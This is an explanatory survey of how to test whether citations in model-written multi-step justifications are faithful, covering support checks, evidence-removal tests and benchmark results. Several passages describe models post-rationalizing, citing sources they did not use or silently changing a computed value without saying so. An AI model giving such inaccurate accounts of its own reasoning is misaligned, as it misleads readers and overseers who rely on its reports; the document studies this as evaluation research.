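# Faithfulness of cited evidence in model-written justifications for multi-step reasoning

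## What it means for cited evidence to be faithful

Language models that answer questions from documents usually attach citations that point the reader to a supporting sentence or passage. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and adds them to the model's input before it writes the answer. The model's justification is the text it gives to explain its conclusion, including its steps and citations. A reader can open a cited passage to check whether it backs the statement, but can't tell from the justification whether the passage played any part in producing the answer. A citation is faithful if the passage both backs the statement and helped to produce it.

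A small example makes the difference visible. Where is the manuscript by Evan Hale's son on display? The model has four sentences to work with:

- S1: Evan Hale's son, Liam Hale, wrote *Winter Letters*.
- S2: *Winter Letters* is on display at Harbor Museum.
- S3: Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*.
- S4: *Cedar Pages* is on display at West Museum.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) invented these people and manuscripts for a benchmark so that no model could know them beforehand. Reaching the answer, Harbor Museum, takes two hops, where a hop is a link that joins facts from different places. The first hop leads from Evan Hale's son to *Winter Letters*, and the second leads from *Winter Letters* to the museum. A parallel chain of facts about the nephew leads to the wrong museum.

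Suppose the model writes that Liam Hale, Evan Hale's son, wrote *Winter Letters* (citing S1) and that it is on display at Harbor Museum (citing S2). An auditor can ask whether the cited text supports each claim, whether the model used that text, whether an expert would have cited the same sentences, and whether all the steps are there. The justification passes on support, expert agreement and completeness, but the auditor can't tell from reading it whether the model used the cited text. The model may have chosen Harbor Museum because it is the first museum in the text, and then picked two sentences that fit. Such a model would still answer Harbor Museum if S1 were deleted.

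Justifications can also fail in other ways. A model that did use S1 and S2 might write only that the manuscript is at Harbor Museum, citing S2. This omits the hop that identifies *Winter Letters* as the right manuscript, and a reader who opens S2 finds no mention of the Hales. A model might instead write that Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages* (S3), that *Cedar Pages* is at West Museum (S4), and that the answer is therefore West Museum. Both citations are accurate, but no expert would have cited either source, because the question is about a son. If the model relied completely on S3 and S4, the justification is still faithful, because it accurately reports the model's mistaken reasoning.

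### The definition, and the Berlin example

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, gave the definition that several later studies build on. A citation is faithful when three conditions hold:

1. The cited document was among those the model had in its context.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

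The second condition by itself is citation correctness. A faithful citation has to be correct, but a correct one may still be unfaithful.

The claim that needs support is usually longer than the few words marked with a citation. In the model they studied, the cited spans had a median length of four tokens (words or pieces of words). In one of their examples, the citation is attached only to the word "tallest", but the claim that needs support is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Similarly, the evidence cited at "Harbor Museum" has to support the whole claim about the son's manuscript.

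In their main example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, which most models know without help, and the model answers Berlin, citing two documents. Document 1 says that Berlin is the capital, while document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1, the citation to document 1 is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and then found a passage that agreed, the same citation is correct but post-rationalized. The citation to document 2 is post-rationalized and also wrong, because the document mentions Berlin without saying it is the capital. The faithful and post-rationalized citations to document 1 look identical on the page, which makes the problem awkward.

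A cited passage can also influence a model without supporting the statement it is cited for. For example, a model might draw on a note that Bonn is no longer the capital and cite it for the statement about Berlin. The citation fails because the note does not contain that statement.

Wallat and colleagues concede that the definition is abstract and derive two more concrete requirements from it. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it another way. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should not change. They left the first requirement to future work because they did not think current methods could reveal enough about the model's inner workings to check it. They tested the second by inserting words from an answer into documents the model had not cited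 for it. In the worst condition, the model switched its citation to a document with the inserted words 57 percent of the time.

Researchers in this field use "faithfulness" inconsistently, so readers should check what a "faithfulness score" measures. Some authors call plain correctness "answer faithfulness". *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) approximates faithfulness by how close in meaning the cited span is to the claim, a measure on which the post-rationalized Berlin citation would score extremely well. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also distinguish faithfulness to the evidence (whether the answer relied on the cited passage) from faithfulness within the reasoning chain (whether the written steps match the searches, the findings and the answer). The two can differ, because a search agent can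 describe its search accurately and still credit the wrong passage.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the underlying distinction for all explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

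They concluded that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who already understand the model don't need the explanation, and people who don't can only say whether it sounds right. Reference answers written by humans don't help either, because they record what a model should have done. To show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, they imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decided.

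If a physician or a judge would have cited the same sentences as the model, that is evidence that the justification is a good argument, but not that the model used those sentences.

Barez, Wu and colleagues use "faithful" more broadly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call a model's written reasoning faithful only if it is sound by the standards of its field, causally relevant to the conclusion, and complete. By this definition, the West Museum justification is unfaithful because its reasoning is bad. Jacovi and Goldberg could accept it as perfectly faithful, since they insist that a wrong prediction needs explaining just as much as a right one. The narrower usage seems better for an audit, because a bad argument and a false account of where an argument came from need different fixes.

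Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so there will always be an input where it departs from what the model did. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same graded view, but adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. This matters for citations because comparing a citation with its source can show that the citation is incorrect, but can never show that the model didn't use the source. A high score on such a comparison is therefore weak evidence that the model used the source.

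### What the reader cannot see

Parametric memory is the information a model retains from training, as opposed to what is in the supplied text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical case in which a user asks about a drug interaction, and the model answers from parametric memory, then cites a document that happens to confirm the answer. Although the citation is correct, this is a problem because the reader judges the answer by the standing of a source that the model did not use to produce it. The next answer from memory may be out of date, and the model may still find a passage to cite for it.

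Made-up names like Evan Hale's are meant to keep the model from answering from memory, but Tao and colleagues list two other ways it can bypass a chain of evidence. The text may contain a shortcut that nobody annotated, such as a caption crediting Harbor Museum with "the Hale son's manuscript". Or the model may rely on a surface cue, such as the order in which the museums appear.

Before answering, many current models also generate hidden reasoning, text that users see only in summary or not at all. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* gives the length of this text as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the page's sample usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. OpenAI does not release the raw text but provides a summary on request. Anthropic also returns a summary at most, and many of its models omit even that by default.

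The justification is therefore a second piece of writing. Its two closing sentences would read the same whether the model had weighed S1 against S3 at length beforehand or never looked at S1. Access to the hidden text would help but would not settle which happened. Barez and colleagues describe how a model can calculate the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 in one step and then continue with the correct value, 13, without acknowledging the change. The written steps do not include the calculation that gave 13.

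### Necessity and sufficiency

Reading a justification doesn't reveal which evidence influenced the conclusion, so most tests change the input and observe the output. Evidence is necessary if removing it changes the conclusion, and sufficient if it is enough on its own to reach the conclusion. An evidence unit is the piece that a tester cites or removes, usually a sentence or a passage. S1 and S2 are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone.

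Necessity is trickier because the sentences necessary to the argument can differ from those necessary for the model to answer correctly. Without S1, the remaining sentences don't connect Evan Hale's son with any manuscript. A model may still guess Harbor Museum by elimination, since *Cedar Pages* belongs to the nephew and only one other manuscript is left. Tao and colleagues call a sentence conceptually necessary if deleting it leaves no sufficient path to the answer, and behaviorally necessary if deleting it causes a model that had answered correctly to answer incorrectly. S1 is therefore conceptually necessary, but it isn't behaviorally necessary for the model that guesses.

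An unchanged answer also does not prove that the model ignored the deleted sentence. If a fifth sentence repeated that *Winter Letters* is at Harbor Museum, deleting S2 would not change the answer, even if the model had originally taken it from S2. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their own deletion measure does not show what happened inside the model.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sorts documents by whether the model cited them and whether deleting them changed its output. The problem cases are documents that the model cited but that had no effect, and documents that affected the output but were not cited. In the paper's worked example, on whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality, one cited source had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. That count may be unreliable, because even rewording the answer counts as influence, and Faizan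 and Alharthi set the cut-off for each question so that roughly half the documents pass it. The example illustrates the categories but doesn't show how common they are.

### Why several steps make it harder

No single source sentence states that the son's manuscript is at Harbor Museum. That conclusion follows from S1 and S2 together, so a checker that compares it with either one alone will correctly report no support. If the question adds a hop, such as which town the museum is in, the new step rests partly on a result that exists only in the model's own text. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) observe in *SAFE* that a single unsupported entity or wrong relation can mislead later reasoning. For example, a model that confuses the son with the nephew can get every other step right and still answer West Museum. An average score can hide such an error. A justification with three of its four steps supported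 scores 75 percent, but if the fourth is the link between the son and his manuscript, the justification establishes nothing about the son's manuscript.

A missing citation is easy to overlook when an answer has many others. Wallat and colleagues describe a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which add nothing new for the user, and none on "three months".

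Human reasoning has the same gaps, which matters when it is used as a standard for comparison. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), a written step passes only if the premises cited for it logically entail it. A derivation can establish its conclusion and still contain steps that fail this test. A step with a sound inference can fail because the writer left a premise out of the citation. Kwon and colleagues found no fully checkable path from the passages to the answer in 3 to 14 percent of the questions in three standard multi-hop datasets, although they used a language model for the extraction, and it may have missed some paths.

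### The order of the checks

An auditor does best to begin with the check that needs least.

| Check | What it asks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the cited text back the step? | Text only |
| Removal of evidence | Does the conclusion change when the cited text is gone? | Repeated runs |
| Planted text | Does the citation follow matching words? | Repeated runs |
| Influence through written steps | Does the conclusion depend on the steps as written? | Repeated runs with edited steps, or model internals |
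| Comparison with experts | Would a specialist rely on the same evidence? | Experts' recorded evidence and steps |
| Missing steps | Which parts of the argument are absent? | Experts' recorded steps, and someone or something to match them |

The support check comes first because a citation that doesn't support its claim fails the definition, whatever caused it. For the rerun tests, the auditor must be able to query the model again on edited text, and for the test of written steps, the auditor must also be able to see and change those steps. Expert references cost the most to collect, and they help judge the argument's quality rather than its origin.

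Researchers disagree about whether reruns can ever be enough to establish faithfulness. Van Dort and Heuss hold that faithfulness can't be observed from inputs and outputs alone, because a model can produce the same words from a document or from memory. Wallat and colleagues still use inputs and outputs, because a citation that breaks a necessary condition for faithfulness must be unfaithful. They can both be right, since a citation can meet that condition and still be unfaithful. Examining a model's internal activations requires more access. Van Dort and Heuss swapped activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one, which they could do because the weights of their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are downloadable. If outsiders can reach a model only through a company's interface, the developer would have to run that test.

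## Checking that each cited sentence supports its step

To check support, the auditor splits the justification into single claims, pairs each claim with its citations, and decides whether the cited text entails the claim. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the claim.

The auditor first splits each sentence into separate claims, because one sentence can make several. "Liam Hale, Evan Hale's son, wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at Harbor Museum" makes two, and S1 supports only the first. The auditor also has to check that the source supports the claim and isn't merely relevant to it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but the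 citation fails because the textbook defines them as infinite sums.

### From AIS to ALCE

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this check for human annotators. Under its scheme, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), source material P supports a statement s if a reader would agree that "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" until it is rewritten to say that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports the rewritten statement, even though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates.

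Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the annotator with an entailment classifier, a model trained on labelled pairs of texts that outputs 1 if the first text entails the second and 0 if it doesn't. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement and reports two scores:

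- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, joined into one text, entail. A statement with no citation scores 0.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that count as precise. A citation scores 0 if its statement lacks full support. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it.

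Suppose the model answers the Evan Hale question in three steps:

1. Liam Hale, Evan Hale's son, wrote *Winter Letters* (S1).
2. *Winter Letters* is on display at Harbor Museum (S2).
3. The manuscript by Evan Hale's son is therefore on display at Harbor Museum (S1, S2).

Each statement follows from its citations, so recall is 3/3. Step 3 needs both S1 and S2 for support, so both count as precise and precision is 4/4. If the model also cited S4 in step 3, recall would stay the same and precision would fall to 4/5, because S1 and S2 support the step without S4. If it cited only S2 there, step 3 would be unsupported, and both scores would fall to 2/3.

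Gao and colleagues found that their classifier agreed with human judgments on 85.1 percent of recall decisions and 77.6 percent of precision decisions. Precision is harder partly because the classifier can't recognise partial support. A passage that supports half of a statement counts as irrelevant if the other citations also cover that half.

ALCE also drops the rewriting that AIS requires, as do most automatic evaluations, according to Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. A classifier that receives "It is on display at Harbor Museum" has no way to know what "it" is. They keep the context by turning the task around: they hide the citation markers for one passage and ask annotators, who see the whole explanation, which sentences should cite it. For the best model they tested, GPT-4, the annotators' choices matched the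 hidden citations with an F1 of about 0.74. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score.)

### How far to trust the checker

A support score depends heavily on who or what checks the citations. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers and got unsupported rates from about 3 percent to about 18 percent. They also tested the checkers on 208 claims with human labels. The most lenient one accepted 90 percent of the good citations but caught only 54 percent of the bad ones. The strictest, a small entailment classifier, caught 97 percent of the bad ones but accepted only 25 percent of the good ones. Most of the difference in the unsupported rates therefore came from strict checkers rejecting sound citations. An unsupported rate of 12 percent,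 for example, means little unless the auditor names the checker.

Newer model graders haven't removed the problem. Leung and colleagues tested eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a report they had seeded with errors. The graders' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close to rank the models. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) judges combined sources for recall and single sources for precision, as ALCE does, and reports 73.1 out of 100 for its best grader. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends using automatic checkers only for triage and a human rubric for high-stakes claims, which seems right.

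With that caution, correctness has improved since 2023, when the best models in ALCE did not fully support about half of their statements on one set of open-ended questions. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) cites a later evaluation in which most citations were correct, though longer answers left more claims uncovered. Medical answers look worse. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) cites an audit in which a model grader found that at least half of the responses were not fully supported by their web sources. Long searches also seem to reduce support. Leung and colleagues cite a test of 14 models in which factual support fell by about 42 percent as the number of tool calls grew from 2 to 150.

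### What several steps add

Gao and colleagues left multi-hop questions out of ALCE, and multi-step justifications contain three kinds of statement that a sentence-by-sentence check handles badly.

When a step combines passages, the checker has to read them together and may need knowledge that none of them contains. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of adding up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Besides checking the sum, the checker has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

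Other steps rest only on earlier steps. If the model wrote step 3 of the Hale answer without citations, ALCE would give it 0 for recall, even though it follows from steps 1 and 2. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish groundedness (whether a step agrees with the source material) from validity (whether it is free of logical errors, often judged by whether earlier steps entail it). An auditor needs to check both, because a step that follows from a false earlier step is still valid. Such a step should pass only if the steps it relies on have also passed.

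A model may also write that the sources don't give the manuscript's location. No sentence entails that statement, so the checker has to read everything the model was given and confirm that the location isn't there.

### StepGap

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that deals with all three. The checker works on models that search as they reason, so each step comes with the passages the model had just retrieved. A failed step gets one of three labels: contradicted claim, irrelevant evidence, or missing bridge, which means that the evidence is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. A language model runs the checker's first three stages, and an entailment classifier runs the last two.

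- Stage A checks that the step is about the right entity and relation. A step about Evan Hale's nephew would fail here as a contradicted claim.
- Stage B applies to steps that say the answer cannot be determined. If the evidence does contain the answer, the step is a contradicted claim.
- Stage C checks that the retrieved text is about the right entity, and labels it irrelevant evidence if not. Otherwise it extracts a supporting quote of 5 to 20 words.
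- Stage D compares the quote with the claim. The step passes if the quote entails it, and fails as a contradicted claim or a missing bridge if not.
- Stage E handles final answers for which Stage C found no quote. It tries passages from earlier steps, and if none entails the answer, the label is irrelevant evidence.

This design has two problems that an auditor who borrows it should fix. First, an intermediate step passes automatically if Stage C finds no quote for it, which is too lenient. Second, Stage E tries the earlier passages one at a time, but a multi-hop conclusion, such as step 3 of the Hale answer, may follow only from two passages combined.

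Ji and colleagues tested StepGap on 181 steps from 82 multi-hop questions. Human annotators had found gaps in 59 percent of the steps. StepGap's F1 for finding these gaps was 72.0, against 70.1 for a version that used a language model at every stage, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scores are lower than the roughly 74 that a checker would get by flagging every step. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on steps with and without gaps, is more informative here. StepGap's was 60.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for flagging every step.

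The argument for StepGap is that each stage is useful. Removing any stage lowered its score, while removing three of the four stages tested in the all-language-model version raised that version's score. The evidence on missing bridges, probably the most interesting label for multi-hop work, is thin because the test set had only nine and the annotators often disagreed about them.

StepGap also flagged a gap in 12 of the 13 questions that the model had answered correctly. Ji and colleagues take these to be lucky answers. Many may be, but about three in ten of StepGap's flags were wrong, so some are probably false alarms. When Ji and colleagues used the labels as a training reward, accuracy rose from 32.1 to 35.4 percent for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and fell from 28.1 to 25.4 percent for another, Llama-3.1-8B.

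### Scoring against sentences that people marked

An entailment check doesn't show whether a citation was the right one for the question. The nephew's justification cites S3 and S4 accurately, and both of its factual steps pass the check. One remedy is to compare the citations with sentences that people marked in advance.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers read Wikipedia paragraphs, usually two that shared a link, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. For a question about the former band of a singer in Mother Love Bone, workers marked five of the eight sentences. Yang and colleagues score a system by the F1 between its chosen sentences and the marked ones. They also compute a joint F1 by multiplying answer precision by evidence precision, doing the same for recall, and combining the two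 products. Their system scored 59.0 on answers, 66.6 on evidence and 41.4 jointly. Workers agreed with each other less about the evidence than about the answers, so systems shouldn't be expected to match the marked sentences perfectly.

ProvenAI, the system by Faizan and Alharthi, applies the same idea to document titles:

- Precision (P) = cited titles that match a marked title ÷ all cited titles
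- Recall (R) = marked titles that match a cited title ÷ all marked titles
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision and recall here measure overlap with a reference, whereas ALCE's versions measure support. If S1 and S2 are the marked evidence and each counts as a document, a model that cites S1, S2 and S4 has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. One that cites only S2 has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. The nephew's justification scores 0.

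On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, ProvenAI's average citation score was 71.55 percent, but 53.53 percent of its answers were correct. Picking the right documents is easier than finding the answer in them, so a model can cite the right documents and still answer incorrectly. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the small 3-billion-parameter model they used made arithmetic mistakes or phrased correct answers in ways that their string matching rejected. Models also sometimes give the right answer but cite the wrong documents.

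The citation score also gives partial credit, whereas an answer is marked right or wrong. HotpotQA questions have two marked documents, so a model that found one of them every time, and cited nothing else, would average 67 percent. A model could therefore score 71.55 with many broken reasoning chains. A matching title also doesn't show that the document supports the claim it is cited for, so this score can't replace the entailment check.

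### Wrong evidence and misread evidence

A model that answers wrongly may have picked the wrong evidence or misread the right evidence. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) separated these two errors in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used 300 items from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence: SciFact (scientific claims), MultiRC (reading comprehension), WikiAttack (personal attacks in Wikipedia comments), Evidence Inference (comparisons of medical treatments) and HealthFC (health claims). The models quoted their evidence before answering.

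On SciFact, GPT-4's quotes matched the marked evidence with an F1 of 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On MultiRC the scores were closer, at 0.71 and 0.59. Part of the SciFact gap probably comes from the dataset itself, because some items have no marked evidence. When GPT-4 wrongly labels one of these as supported, any sentence it quotes can't match.

For each wrong answer, Elbakian and Carton then asked whether the model had found the marked evidence, and whether it answered correctly when they handed it that evidence. Their counts for both models and all five datasets add up to 507 wrong answers:

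| What went wrong | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the evidence, but right when given it | 114 | 22% |
| Found the evidence plus misleading extra text | 156 | 31% |
| Found the evidence and misread it | 155 | 31% |
| Missed the evidence, and wrong even when given it | 82 | 16% |

Wrong evidence (the first two rows) accounts for 53 percent of the errors, and misreading accounts for 31 percent. The proportions vary a lot by task. GPT-4 missed evidence it could have used in 40 of its 55 HealthFC errors and misread what it had found in 46 of its 77 WikiAttack errors. Both models ran with some randomness, so a few of the answers that changed when the models received the evidence may have changed by chance.

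### Citations that pass without having been used

None of these scores can show that the model used what it cited. The post-rationalized citation in the Berlin example passes the AIS question and the entailment classifier, and it would also match a human-marked sentence.

This happened in one of ALCE's baselines, where ChatGPT answered questions without seeing any documents and a search tool then attached the closest passage to each statement. Those passages could not have influenced the answers, yet on one set of factual questions 26.7 percent of the statements passed as fully supported. The figure was 73.6 percent when ChatGPT read the passages first, but the gap is not evidence that the check detects whether a passage influenced an answer. Gao and colleagues found that the answers from memory were often correct but worded unlike any passage, which made a match hard to find. A model that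 can see the passages while it writes can fit its wording to them, so its post-rationalized citations would probably pass far more often.

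## Removing cited evidence to see whether the conclusion changes

In a removal test, the auditor deletes a piece of cited evidence, asks the model the same question again, and sees whether the conclusion changes. A support check compares a citation with its source without querying the model that wrote the citation.

### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the evidence units. For the Evan Hale question these are single sentences. In longer texts a whole passage often works better, because the rest of a passage may repeat what the deleted sentence said.
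2. Ask the question with the full text and record the conclusion.
3. Delete one unit, leave everything else as it was, and ask again. Then restore that unit and delete the next.
4. Compare each new conclusion with the original, ignoring differences in wording.
5. As a control, delete unrelated text of the same length and ask once more.

Suppose the model answers Harbor Museum with the full text and when the auditor deletes a background sentence of similar length, but answers West Museum without S1 and "unknown" without S2. Its answer then depends on both cited sentences. A model that just names the first museum in the text would keep its answer without S1 but switch to West Museum without S2, because only S2 mentions Harbor Museum. Deleting the sentence that contains the answer changes the output of almost any model that relies on the text, however badly it reasons, so deleting the sentence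 for an earlier hop is a better test of whether the model followed the chain.

A control is needed because deleting any text can change an answer. In their REALHOP audit, Tao and colleagues took the control text from outside all the annotated evidence and matched its length to that of the deleted evidence within five tokens or 5 percent, whichever was larger. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four hops, about 97 percent of correct answers survived the control deletion, while about 75 percent survived deleting a supporting paragraph. The control text could come from several places at once, so it matched the amount of missing text but not its position.

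A rerun with nothing deleted is also worth doing, since models don't always repeat themselves. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that GPT-6.1 Sol went from right to wrong or the reverse on 3 percent of questions when the input was identical. (The planted-text test has an equivalent control, a rerun with nothing planted.)

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comparing final answers misses smaller effects. If a deletion lowers the model's probability for Harbor Museum from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same even though the evidence clearly mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined two scores that use the probability itself:

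- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full text, r is the evidence that the explanation points to, and m is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose on the full text. Suppose a model gives Harbor Museum a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without S1 and S2, and 0.85 with only S1 and S2. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because a high comprehensiveness score means the model lost confidence without the evidence, and a sufficiency score near zero means the model was almost as confident with the evidence alone as with the full text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means more sufficient evidence. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model was more confident without the evidence, which is odd if the evidence was the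 reason for its answer.

In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on movie reviews, a classifier's attention weights (internal weights on each word) matched the human-marked evidence better than LIME, which estimates each word's importance by altering the input. Yet removing the words LIME chose had more effect on the prediction, with a comprehensiveness score of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for randomly chosen words.

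For models that write free text, *AttriBoT* (2024) scores each source by how much the log-probability of the whole original response falls when that source is removed. Computing these "leave-one-out" scores takes one run per source, plus one with the full text. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies' interfaces don't provide, so an auditor who sees only text has to compare the answers the model gives with and without each source.

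### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), from Tao and colleagues, needs only answers. It uses the questions that a model answered correctly with the full text, and asks how often removing one piece of evidence prevents the correct answer:

BNR = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Hᵢ) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

N is the number of questions the model answers correctly with the full text, and Hᵢ is the number of evidence targets in question i, usually one per hop. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without target h, and 0 otherwise.

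Suppose a model correctly answers three questions with 2, 3 and 4 hops, and an auditor removes the cited evidence for one hop at a time. Removal breaks the answer for one hop of the two-hop question, one hop of the three-hop question, and none of the four-hop question. The questions score 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so BNR is (1/2 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 27.8 percent. Pooling all nine removals, two of which broke the answer, would give 2/9, or 22.2 percent. The pooled figure is lower here because the four-hop question supplies four of the nine removals, whereas BNR counts each question equally.

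Neither figure includes the number of questions that needed their whole chain, which is zero in this example. An auditor who cares about complete arguments should report that number too.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) is a forerunner of BNR. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, in which a model finds each fact separately and never connects them. One of its example questions is which country became independent when the Cold War started. If only one passage gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started.

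For a two-fact question, Trivedi and colleagues' probe runs the model once without each fact and keeps the more confident of the two answers. If that answer is correct, the model didn't need both facts together. For questions with more facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups, and the reasoning counts as disconnected if any division yields a correct answer. XLNet, a large model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but they attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining facts.

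### What REALHOP found in existing benchmarks

Tao and colleagues audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other benchmarks. Two of these, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, are standard multi-hop datasets. The other two are designed to be harder. FalseCoTQA adds false chains of reasoning to MuSiQue questions, and Plausible Distractors adds paragraphs to HotpotQA that lead to a wrong answer. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. BNR covers only the questions that a model answered correctly with the full text, and the other three columns give accuracy over all questions.

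| Benchmark | BNR | Full text | Control | One piece of evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

For MuSiQue, the removed evidence was one supporting paragraph. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was the marked sentences from one Wikipedia article. In the two harder sets, the false chains stayed in the text throughout.

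The BNRs for the three standard datasets are surprisingly low. If the answer to a two-hop question appears in only one place, any model that depends on the text should fail when that place is deleted, so the BNR should be at least 50 percent. Of the 790 MuSiQue questions, 430 have two hops, 244 have three and 116 have four, which lowers the expected minimum to about 41 percent. The measured BNR was only 27.4 percent, so models often gave the right answer without the paragraph that was supposed to contain it. They may have remembered the answer, found it elsewhere in the text, or guessed it, which is easy when the answer is yes or no.

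The averages for the two harder sets are close to those minimums, so they don't show that models needed the earlier hops. They show only that removing something mattered about as often as losing the answer would. Part of FalseCoTQA's figure probably comes from deletion in general, because DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 63.0 to 55.8 percent there when the control removed an ordinary distractor. The BNR formula doesn't subtract the control result, so readers need to see both the BNR and the control result.

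### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that answering them would require every hop. In their example, the Evan Hale question was originally about Alan Reed, a manuscript called *River Notes* and North Museum. They replaced these names with invented ones and inserted the new facts into the original passages.

They also split some facts across two sentences. For instance, an exhibition catalogue's listing of *Winter Letters* under entry E7 is in one sentence, and Harbor Museum is given as the venue for entry E7 in another. Neither sentence alone is enough to show that the manuscript was at the museum.

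Finally, they added complete competing chains, such as the one about the nephew. Each hop has at least one competing chain that goes wrong at that hop, so a model that ignores the relation there can reach a wrong answer. Language models wrote the new text, and the researchers used automatic and model-run checks to find missing facts, ambiguous names and unintended correct answers. Human annotators later judged 98 of 100 sampled questions sound. The researchers finalized the dataset before running any removals, so they did not get a high BNR by keeping only the questions that produced one.

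Average BNR rose from 27.4 percent on the original questions to 94.4 percent on the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt questions were harder, with full-text accuracy between 68.5 and 83.5 percent depending on the model. That difficulty doesn't explain the rise, because BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. In the control, deleting background text made 7 to 10 percent of correct answers fail, up from 2 to 3 percent on the original questions, so some of the 94.4 percent reflects sensitivity to deletion in general.

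A smaller experiment on 73 questions shows where the rise comes from. BNR was 23.3 percent on the original questions, 57.9 percent with the invented names and rewritten evidence, and 91.3 percent when the competing chains were also added. Memory is only part of the problem, because a model can work out which museum the question is about without S1 if the text mentions just one manuscript and one museum.

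The same three models produced both the 27.4 and the 94.4 percent figures. BNR therefore depends on both the model and the text, and a low value on one benchmark doesn't mean that the model ignores evidence in general.

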